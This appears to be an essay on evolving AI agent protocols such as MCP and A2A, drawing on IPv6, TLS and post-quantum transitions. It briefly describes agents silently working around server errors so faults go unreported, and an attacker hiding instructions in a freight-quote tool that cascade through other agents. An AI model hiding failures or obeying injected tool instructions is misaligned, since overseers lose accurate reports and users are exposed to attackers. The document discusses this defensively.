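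Even a low rate of faulty software can block a change to a standard. Suppose 2 per cent of suppliers' servers reject any message with an unfamiliar entry, and a purchasing agent asks 50 suppliers for a quote. The chance that at least one server rejects the message is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. The first manufacturer to use the new entry would see failures in most of its purchasing rounds, while its competitors would see none, so it would probably switch the entry off.

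*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020; RFC 8701) proposes keeping a standard changeable by sending unfamiliar values all the time. When a browser opens a TLS connection, it sends lists of options, such as the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks from them. GREASE reserves 16 meaningless values for most of these lists, and the browser adds one or more of them at random. A correct server ignores them and chooses a real option, while a faulty one breaks the connection. Its programmer then finds the fault while the software is new and few people use it, instead of years later when engineers need to add a real option.

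The details are meant to stop programmers from cheating, even by accident. The reserved values are spread out, and browsers choose among them at random, so it is easier to ignore all unknown values than to write code that recognises these. A browser must close the connection if a server selects one. After a failure, it should not retry without the meaningless value, since that would hide the fault GREASE is meant to expose. For the same reason, Benjamin suggests keeping the positions of the values fixed for a while, perhaps for one software release. Otherwise, if a fault appeared at random in a quarter of connections, a single automatic retry would hide three quarters of the failures.

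GREASE has revealed faults in TLS software, but Thomson and Pauly say that its effectiveness elsewhere is unproven. It tests only whether software ignores values it doesn't recognize, so it couldn't have kept TLS's old rule for choosing the highest common version working. Using it also means accepting broken connections now to allow for changes that may never come. Browser makers can do that because a browser that fails on a few sites is still useful, and because site owners quickly repair a site that fails in a popular browser. A small manufacturer that needs its pumps can't tolerate failed connections or get others to fix them quickly.

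AI agents add two complications. In ordinary software, an unknown value reaches only the code that reads messages, but in an agent it may also reach the model, which might try to act on it or report an attack. Protocol designers should therefore use random characters for these values and have the client remove them before the model sees the message. Agents are also good at working around errors. If a supplier's server rejects an unfamiliar entry, a purchasing agent may rephrase the request or choose another supplier, and the fault will go unfixed. Thomson and Pauly recommend automatic error reports wherever software recovers by itself, which is especially important for agents.

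Real use keeps an extension mechanism working better than meaningless values do. MCP's mechanism has already had some real use, since Model Context Protocol lists final versions of extensions for long-running tasks, skills and events. Restarting a mechanism later is much harder, as DNS shows. Some servers could not handle DNS's general extension mechanism, so other software switched it off when talking to them. Operators had to agree on a date in 2019 to remove this workaround. Doing so took enormous coordination and made a small number of sites unreachable for most people.

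### Rules for removing old features

Until 2026, MCP's maintainers had no set procedure for removing a feature. They called one feature "deprecated" and another "soft-deprecated", and developers could not tell whether the two terms meant different things or when either feature would be removed. The maintainers removed batching without warning but set no date for removing HTTP+SSE. They wrote in their design principles that removing anything was "nearly impossible".

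Large companies complained about the "corrosive tech debt" of supporting old versions of the Model Context Protocol indefinitely. The maintainers responded with SEP-2596, a policy now listed as final on the protocol's official site. It puts every feature in one of three states. An active feature has no planned removal. A deprecated feature still works, but new software should not adopt it and existing software should migrate away from it. A removed feature is absent from the next version of the standard but stays in the documentation of older versions.

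Anyone may propose deprecating a feature if a maintainer sponsors the proposal. The proposal must show that something better has replaced the feature, that the feature carries a risk nobody can fix in place, or that hardly anyone uses it. It must also include guidance for developers on what to use instead, and any replacement must be in the standard by the time the deprecation takes effect. The Core Maintainers decide, and the Lead Maintainers can veto, according to Delimarsky's list of roles.

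The feature must then remain deprecated for at least twelve months after the release of the version that first marks it as deprecated. After that, the Core Maintainers may remove it in any new version. They do not need a second proposal, because the community has already debated the decision, although Model Context Protocol's *Deprecation policy*, in the project's documentation for PHP developers, still says that they do. The Core Maintainers can shorten the wait to as little as ninety days if nobody can fix the feature in place and either attackers are exploiting it or someone has published a security advisory about it.

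The maintainers chose twelve months because it covers two of the six-month release cycles they were discussing. The makers of the main development kits would have one cycle to add support for the replacement, and everyone else would have the other. Some had suggested a year of full support followed by a year of deprecation, but people were reluctant to promise more while agents were changing so fast.

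As written, the policy lengthens Collingridge's response time. Suppose MCP releases a new version every January and July, and someone finds a serious design mistake in February 2027. The maintainers approve a deprecation in April, and it takes effect in July. They can remove the feature in July 2028 at the earliest, 17 months after the discovery. Under the ninety-day exception, the waiting period ends in October 2027, but they still can't remove the feature until the next release in January 2028, 11 months after the discovery. To act faster in an emergency, they would have to release an extra version.

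But the harm usually ends when owners switch to a replacement, rather than when the old feature is removed from the text. The replacement can appear on the day the old feature is deprecated, so attentive owners can switch at once. Inattentive owners were slow to switch even without a policy, as with HTTP+SSE. When AI companies retired models, longer notice seemed to reduce late moves. A firm date a year away may therefore get most owners to switch sooner than an open-ended warning would, although nobody has yet measured this for a protocol.

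The promise probably does little to delay the removal of a widely used feature, because migration would take a year or more anyway. It causes a much longer delay for a new feature that few people use. Had the policy applied to batching, the maintainers could have deprecated it in June 2025 but could not have removed it before the version of July 2026, so the mistake would have lasted 16 months instead of 84 days. The policy protects new features as much as old ones, although Collingridge would expect new features to be the easiest to correct. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, has experimental features with shorter notice periods. MCP's maintainers acknowledge the problem but have left a similar category for later. Adding it would be the most useful improvement to the policy.

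The policy also relies on developers seeing the warnings. The main development kits must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn anyone who uses them. But a developer who rarely updates may go straight from a version that predates the warning to one that no longer has the feature, and someone who doesn't use an official kit gets no warning. The maintainers have discussed putting a warning in the messages themselves but have not required it. Without shared usage data, they have to rely on the kit makers to tell them how many people use each feature.

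It is too early to say whether the maintainers will keep to the policy when that is inconvenient. According to the software company Zuplo, they have not yet removed any feature under it, and the July 2026 version deleted sessions and the opening handshake without deprecating them first. The first proper test will probably come in the second half of 2027, when sampling and roots should become eligible for removal.

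### Whether to standardise now

All of these techniques assume that there is a standard to write, but people disagree about whether agents are ready for one. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) argues for a single protocol, by analogy with the ones that joined separate computer networks into the internet. Sharma and colleagues consider a single protocol too rigid, and point out that the internet's simple protocols beat OSI, a more elaborate official design. But they also think waiting is a mistake, because dominant companies tend to settle the matter in their own favour. They give the example of messaging apps, whose users still can't write to people on most other apps.

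They also argue that translating between protocols creates extra work and risk. They compare eight ways of connecting agents. Translating between every pair would mean maintaining 28 translators, and each change to one protocol could break seven of them. Attackers could also target the translators, as they have targeted the bridges between cryptocurrency networks. Agents that write their own translators reduce the labour, but not the extra risk. At the Vienna meeting, Suhas Nandakumar said developers face dozens of frameworks, each with its own way of sending messages, and need custom code to join every pair.

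People on the other side fear fixing a design before anyone knows what agents need. This happened in the 1990s, when researchers wrote formal languages for software agents, including KQML and FIPA's. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) notes that FIPA's language relied on agents being cooperative and truthful, which would be a poor assumption for a purchasing agent haggling with a supplier. It adds that MCP and A2A still assume, as the older languages did, that every agent can be made to follow an interface fixed in advance. Sharma and colleagues try to avoid this by letting agents describe themselves in ordinary language, which modern models can read, unlike the agents of the 1990s. That makes the standard more flexible but also makes misunderstandings more likely.

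At the Vienna meeting, Stephen Farrell suggested that the IETF wait for others to produce a working example and then fill the gaps. Grace Rachmany said that what people call fragmentation may just be early experimentation.

| Question put to the Vienna meeting | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for agents to work together clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the proposed scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
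| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you build the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most participants wanted a standard, but few accepted the description of its scope. More than three times as many offered to write or review documents as to build anything. This is a bad sign, because people find a protocol's faults mainly by building and using it. The votes were not binding, and people who attend such a meeting are likely to favour standards already.

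Competition between protocols can supply the missing experience. If three identity schemes run side by side for two years, people can compare how much fraud each one lets through, and a company whose scheme fails can switch to another. David Mooter told Branscombe that the rival groups are tackling the problems in different ways, which a useful trial requires. The number of protocols also tends to shrink without anyone ordering it. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, for example, has merged into A2A.

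Some of the apparent competition isn't real, though. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication than expected between the agent work of two of the main internet standards bodies. *A Technical Taxonomy* expects several protocols to survive because they do different jobs, in layers. And nearly all the protocols that Branscombe lists depend on HTTP, so they offer no alternative if HTTP turns out to be the problem. (The names don't help either. "ACP" can mean a protocol for agent communication, one for coding tools or one for shopping.)

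Having many different protocols causes the most problems where products last a long time. Morabito and Tatipamula worry about premature standards, but also about fragmentation, because of what it did to internet-connected devices. Each manufacturer had its own system, and connecting them often cost more than installing the devices. Robots that support only an abandoned protocol could cause the same trouble for years.

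Most advocates of early standards now ask only for a minimal one, so the two sides are closer than they sound. They still disagree about whether anyone can already tell which parts belong in it. Some parts already qualify, such as a version number, a rule for naming extensions and a fixed address for an agent's description, because they are useful whatever agents turn out to do and make everything else easier to correct. Standards authors should agree on those now. How much authority an agent has, how long a session lasts and what counts as proof of identity all depend on how agents and fraudsters behave, so developers should try rival extensions before standardizing these parts. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (2025) supports a similar division. It finds that agreement on the lower layers that carry data is slow, while developers can adapt the layers above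 quickly at the risk of fragmentation.

### A checklist for reviewing a draft

Reviewers can apply these questions to any draft agent standard, including one for an identity field. The questions about versions and extensions matter most, because a mistake in handling either makes every other mistake in the standard harder to correct.

| Question | Good sign | Reason to send the draft back |
|---|---|---|
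| Does every agent need each required feature? | Two agents cannot do business safely without it. | The authors included it in case someone wants it. |
| Is the safe setting the default? | A developer has to turn protection off deliberately. | Login or spending limits are left for a later version. |
| Can software tell which version it is reading? | Every message states it, in a place that will never move. | The two sides agree once and have to remember. |
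| What happens to unknown additions? | Software ignores them, unless a mark says it must understand them. | Software can ignore a limit on an agent's authority. |
| Will anyone use the extension points from the start? | The standard's own features depend on them, or clients regularly send meaningless values. | The draft reserves a space "for future use". |
| Who hears about failures? | Software reports them automatically, even when the agent finds a way round. | Agents retry silently. |
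| How does a feature leave? | New features have short notice periods, established ones have longer ones, and every removal has a date. | All features get the same promise, or none do. |
| Who has built it? | At least two independent teams have made their software work together. | Many people have offered to review it and few to build it. |

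## Changing a standard that many systems already depend on

Suppose A2A's maintainers add an identity field that turns out to be flawed despite every precaution, and by 2030 criminals have learned to forge it, while 5,000 suppliers check it before they ship pumps. Collingridge's dilemma predicts that replacing the field will be expensive and slow. Late change is still possible, but its difficulty varies widely. Engineers have already replaced, or tried to replace, several internet standards with far more users. One replacement is about half finished after thirty years, while another took less than two years.

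### Three transitions and an emergency

Every device on the internet needs an address, and the original format, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion. Engineers published a replacement, IPv6, in December 1995. It changed little except the length of the addresses. However, *How we measure* (2025), by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that a machine with only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv6. Every machine therefore had to support both formats before anyone could safely switch IPv4 off.

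Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026) reports that 50.10 per cent of Google's users reached it over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first time the share had passed half. The share was 73 per cent in France and 10 per cent in Spain. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reasonably takes the milestone as evidence that IPv6 is a mature protocol, but the end of IPv4 is still far off. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that 54.27 per cent of 5.3 million website hosts measured in August 2026 supported both IPv4 and IPv6, up from 41.35 per cent in January 2022. If that growth stayed linear, the remaining hosts would need about 16 more years. The top million hosts are no further ahead. Common Crawl's *Is one vantage point enough?* (2026) found that 31.7 per cent of them worked over IPv6 from all five of its test locations.

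*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (RFC 8170; Thaler, 2017), a review for the Internet Architecture Board, gives the best explanation for the delay. A transition is easiest when each party is better off moving, even if nobody else does. A website that added IPv6 gained almost nothing, because all its visitors already had IPv4. Engineers also found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which eased the shortage and made moving less urgent. Tax incentives in South Korea and Japan and legal requirements in Belgium and Singapore did little to speed adoption. Use of IPv6 rose significantly only some years after several regions had run out of IPv4 addresses.

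Browser makers retired the first two versions of the encryption protocol TLS much faster. TLS 1.0 dates from 1999 and TLS 1.1 from 2006, and both relied on outdated cryptography. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced together that their browsers would drop both versions in early 2020. According to Mozilla and Google, the old versions accounted for about 1.2 per cent of Firefox's connections and 0.5 per cent of Chrome's. TLS 1.2 had been available for ten years and the great majority of sites already supported it, so most site owners had nothing to do.

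Mozilla removed TLS 1.0 and 1.1 from Firefox in March 2020, then restored them within weeks because some government sites with information about the pandemic still needed them. Google and Microsoft postponed their own changes. By the end of July, Firefox, Chrome and Edge all either blocked sites that supported nothing newer or showed a full-page warning first. The IETF did not formally deprecate the two versions until March 2021.

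In May 2024, about 28 per cent of the popular sites in SSL Pulse, a survey by the security company Qualys, still accepted TLS 1.0. Their owners had little reason to turn it off once browsers had stopped using it.

The third transition, to cryptography that resists quantum computers, is still under way. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet traffic. NIST, the American standards agency, began choosing replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. Under its draft timetable of November 2024, NIST would discourage 2,048-bit RSA keys and methods of similar strength after 2030, and forbid all RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2035. NIST's rules bind only federal systems, but companies that sell to the government have to follow them too.

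One part of the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography has gone quickly. When a browser connects to a site, the two first agree on a secret key, and an eavesdropper who records the exchange today could break it years from now with a quantum computer. Google turned on a quantum-resistant method in Chrome, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, turned it on for its customers. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* reports that more than half of the human traffic the company handled used such methods by late October 2025. Most of those site owners probably never decided to switch. The other part, replacing the digital signatures that prove a site's identity, has barely begun. It requires new certificates and changes to certificate authorities, browsers and some hardware.

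On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found about lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main new cryptography standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the new attack does not break those standards. The group expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST said on 3 December that it was still confident in them. In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

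Organisations therefore have to replace an old standard quickly while researchers are still learning how strong the new one is. The method in Chrome suits that situation because it combines an old technique with a new one and stays secure as long as either holds. It adds some data to each connection, but Collingridge would probably have thought this worthwhile, since organisations would have time to replace one technique if they turned out to be wrong about it.

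PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. On 21 October 2026 its developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation.

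Attackers may have been slow, so the lack of mass attacks does not show that most owners had installed the fixes. The fixes and IPv6 both affected much of the web, but an owner who installed the fixes was safer at once, while the benefit of adopting IPv6 depended on others adopting it too.

| Change | Started | What a party gained by moving alone | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 to IPv6 | December 1995 | Almost nothing while everyone still had IPv4 | 50% of Google's users, March 2026 |
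| End of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | October 2018 | Its site kept working in the main browsers | Blocked or behind a warning in Firefox, Chrome and Edge since July 2020 |
| Quantum-resistant cryptography | August 2024 | Protection for secrets that someone might record now and decrypt later, if the other side had moved too | Over half of Cloudflare's human traffic in October 2025, for key agreement only |
| PHP fixes | 21 October 2026 | Protection from attack the same day | No mass exploitation reported by 26 October |

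### Four steps and how they fail

People who want to replace a widely used standard should first look for the few operators whose decisions many others will follow. They then need a period in which both versions work, an end date for the old version, and someone willing to reject the old version after that date.

Hosting companies have carried out much of the move to IPv6. CircleID reports that Cloudflare, Google Cloud and similar companies can give a website IPv6 without its owner deciding anything. Similarly, among about a million high-ranking domains, the share with IPv6 for email rose by almost 13 percentage points between January 2022 and March 2026, largely because organisations moved their email to Google and Microsoft.

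Changing a default can even rescue a transition that has failed. Explicit Congestion Notification lets network equipment warn a sender that a link is getting busy, so the sender can slow down before data is lost. After its release in 2001, it crashed some home routers, and firewalls began to block it. In the late 2000s, the makers of Linux and Windows set their servers to use it only when the other side requested it, which carried almost no risk. According to Thaler, support among the top million websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 65 per cent in late 2014.

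This first step fails when the operator can change the shared software but not the programs its customers built on it, such as one that uses MCP's old sessions to remember what a buyer has ordered. Counts of systems ready for the new standard also become misleading, because a website can appear ready for IPv6 when only its host is.

An overlap lets people switch at different times, but Thaler warns that the old version may spread further in the meantime, as it did in MCP's registry. Overlaps are also dangerous when the change is meant to improve security, because an attacker can choose the weaker version or pretend not to understand the stronger one. If suppliers accept both the forged identity field and its replacement, criminals will keep using the old field, and the new one will protect nobody until the overlap ends.

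Translators can shorten the wait, but they need their own end date. Thaler observes that software can often translate differences in form but almost never differences in meaning. For example, a translator could convert an old identity field into a new one, but it could not verify that the old one was genuine.

When a deadline for retiring an old standard is postponed, people learn that they can ignore the next one. The card industry's security council first told merchants to stop using early versions of TLS by June 2016, then extended the deadline to June 2018. The United States moved the end of analogue television broadcasts from February to June 2009. Thaler considers a criterion more useful than a date in many cases, such as waiting until use of the old version falls below a set level. But a criterion alone lets slow owners delay the change for everyone, so it seems better to announce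 both, along with the reasons that would justify an extension.

Refusing the old version is the hardest step to take alone. A browser that blocks a site its rivals still open will lose users to them, so competitors have to move together. In 2011 the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, arranged for competing websites to turn on IPv6 on the same day, with a plan to turn it off that night. Some found no problems and left it on. At a second event a year later, companies turned it on permanently. Thaler gives much credit to the Internet Society for bringing competitors together, and to the organisers for announcing the measurements and the fallback plan in advance.

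Even a joint refusal by companies has little effect on people who do not need those companies. It also cuts off some people who do need them and cannot switch in time, as Mozilla found in March 2020.

### Who could force a change among agents

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are in much the same position as the browser makers. Suppose a tool server earns its owner $5,000 a year from agents, and moving it to a new version of MCP would cost $1,000. If one client with a tenth of the traffic refuses the old version, the owner loses $500 a year and may not bother to move. If the three largest companies refuse it together, and their share of the traffic matches their 84 per cent share of the market, the owner loses $4,200 a year. Moving then pays for itself in about three months.

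The companies that run the large clients would be unwise to drop the old version of MCP today. Browser makers dropped the old versions of TLS when about 1 per cent of connections used them, whereas 73 per cent of the MCP servers whose version researchers could observe in November still supported only the old version. The share of tool calls that depend on it is probably much smaller, but only those companies can measure it, and they should publish the figure before setting a date.

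| Who | What they could do | Who would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers and large client applications | Stop connecting to servers that support only the old version | Companies that run their own agents on openly available models |
| Hosting platforms | Update the software under their customers' servers | Customers whose own code depends on the old version |
| Registries | Reject new entries that support only the old version | Servers already listed, and agents that already know a server's address |
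| Payment networks | Refuse payments without the new credential, or make whoever accepts the old one bear the loss | Companies that pay by invoice or through a rival scheme |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Remove the old version from the standard and bring competitors together | Anyone who ignores it |
| Governments | Restrict access to the market, or buy only from companies that comply | Small toolmakers, and companies abroad that do not sell there |

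Registries could act first by rejecting new servers that use the old standard, because this breaks nothing that already works and would at least stop the number of such servers from growing. Hosting platforms could move many of the existing ones. A single operator apparently did this, accounting for most of the MCP conversions that researchers observed.

Payment networks have the most influence over the forged identity field. In October 2015 the American card networks stopped covering certain kinds of fraud for shops that had no chip readers. These shops could still accept a magnetic stripe, but they had to pay if the card was counterfeit. A similar rule for the old identity field would be gentler than a ban, because a supplier, which knows its customers, could still choose to accept the field at its own risk. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent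 systems*, report that Mastercard already launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that tells the shop and both banks when an agent has made a purchase. However, manufacturers commonly pay by invoice for an order such as 400 pumps, so the card networks have less influence there than in retail.

Expiring credentials could offer another way to change a standard, but no such system exists yet for agents. If agents carried credentials that expired after 30 days, the issuer could switch to a new kind, and the last of the old ones would stop working a month later. Websites have something similar in the free, automatically renewed certificates that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, made nearly universal. Reid and colleagues point out that agents have no equivalent issuer, and that frequent renewal suits long-running agents poorly. Expiring credentials might still be worth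 the trouble, because they would build in regular opportunities for change before anyone needed them.

The Agentic AI Foundation can change the text of MCP and A2A but cannot make anyone follow it. Its best role is probably the one the Internet Society played for IPv6. Competing companies support the foundation, so it could get them to agree on a threshold and a date.

There is a good case for using the large companies' power. MCP's remaining server owners may take years to move on their own, and three companies could shorten that to months. The companies could also reverse a mistake quickly, as Mozilla did, so the refusal itself does fairly well on Collingridge's tests. When an old version is insecure, an owner who keeps it often harms others.

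One objection to relying on this power is that it is itself an entrenched dependency. A company that can make thousands of owners abandon an old version of MCP can also make them adopt an extension that suits its own products, or abandon MCP altogether. A hobbyist whose server becomes unreachable has nobody to appeal to. Each change that the large companies push through gives developers another reason to build for those companies first, which makes the next change easier to force and the companies harder to replace. If one of them later became the problem, nobody in the ecosystem would have comparable power to use against it.

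Separating the decision from its enforcement would remove some of the danger. The Foundation could decide which version to retire and publish the threshold, and the large clients could agree to refuse only versions it had retired. They would have to apply the rule to their own servers on the same day. A determined company could still ignore the arrangement, but everyone could see that it had. In an emergency, the clients might have to refuse a version before the Foundation had time to decide, with a review afterwards.

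### What public bodies can do, and how fast

Sometimes a dangerous fault needs stopping within hours, long before anyone can agree on a new version of the standard. The Gradient Institute examined this problem in the report by Reid and colleagues, which the Australian government commissioned and published in August 2026. The report distinguishes agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet in the open with no common authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary for general readers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, compares the shared-rules arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because the two national regulators involved work within a common framework.

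Shared rules make later change easier, because a marketplace can set a deadline in its terms and exclude anyone who misses it. In an open network, nobody can enforce such a deadline. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a popular tool for freight quotes. One registry can remove the tool, but agents that already have its address will keep calling it, and some will pass the instructions to other agents in their summaries. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can stop such a cascade through shared systems.

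Most of the parts for a joint response exist. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that pause trading, software registries can restore earlier versions, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to attacks. But halting agents would require marketplaces, registries and identity providers to act together, and Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought them together. The legal protection for an operator that stops other people's business is also unclear. Because three companies hold most of the market, an agreement among a few operators could still stop a large share of agents, though competition authorities might object to rivals jointly cutting off a supplier.

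Stopping the agents would not undo what they had done. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that restoring an earlier state works only if there is a safe state to return to. For example, a supplier that has shipped pumps to an impostor has no safe state to restore.

Reid and colleagues warn that identity systems, monitoring and circuit breakers are cheaper to build while open agent systems are forming, and may be expensive or impossible to add once many agents operate at scale. Engineers added encryption and congestion warnings to the internet when it was already in use, which suggests that late additions are more likely to be expensive than impossible. But those improvements were useful long before everyone had them. A circuit breaker that covers half the agents may do little in a fast-moving cascade, so it is less suited to gradual adoption than IPv6 was.

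The report maps who could act and makes no policy recommendations, so it does not commit the Australian government to build anything. In the United States, NIST went a little further in February 2026, when it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST began by collecting comments, and it cannot order private companies to adopt the resulting standards. Its work on cryptography took almost eight years from the call for proposals to the first standards, although adapting existing identity standards to agents should be quicker than developing new mathematics.

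Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind most agents run on. It can demand information, require corrections, restrict or recall a model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gardhouse and colleagues write that authorities can in some circumstances also ask online services to restrict access to the interfaces people use to reach an AI system. Such a restriction could take effect quickly, at least for agents that depend on a hosted service.

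Getting these powers took much longer. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, three months before Anthropic launched MCP. By the time enforcement began, MCP was on its fifth version. The EU has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The powers are also poorly suited to shared standards. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act treats AI as a set of separate products, each with a known provider and fairly stable risks. A company that runs a tool server is usually neither a model provider nor an AI system provider under the Act, so the Commission has little direct authority over it. The code of practice for general-purpose models mentions ways to identify agents, communication protocols and incident monitoring, but does not require any of them. To make thousands of server owners adopt a new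 version of MCP, the Commission would probably have to pressure OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and would therefore depend, like everyone else, on the power concentrated in those companies.

The Commission's AI Office is also short of staff. It had about 125 people in late 2025, spread over six units with many other duties, while the experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Senior technical staff at the Office earn roughly $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the Office start by pooling the information that companies already have to report under the Act, since no single company can see the whole ecosystem. This would help it find out which versions people use and who depends on them, which is an early step in any transition.

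The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems interact, published a memo in September 2026 that came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution. The announcement, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, lists standard identifiers for agents, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and incident reporting. It also recommends incentives such as liability, insurance and procurement standards.

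The incentives probably deserve the most attention when planning a transition, because the lack of a private benefit slowed IPv6 more than any shortage of good engineering did. Procurement is the quickest incentive for a government to use. A ministry that buys purchasing agents could require its suppliers to support the new identity field by a fixed date, and refuse the old field in its own systems after that. This would need no new law, and suppliers could offer the updated software to their other customers.
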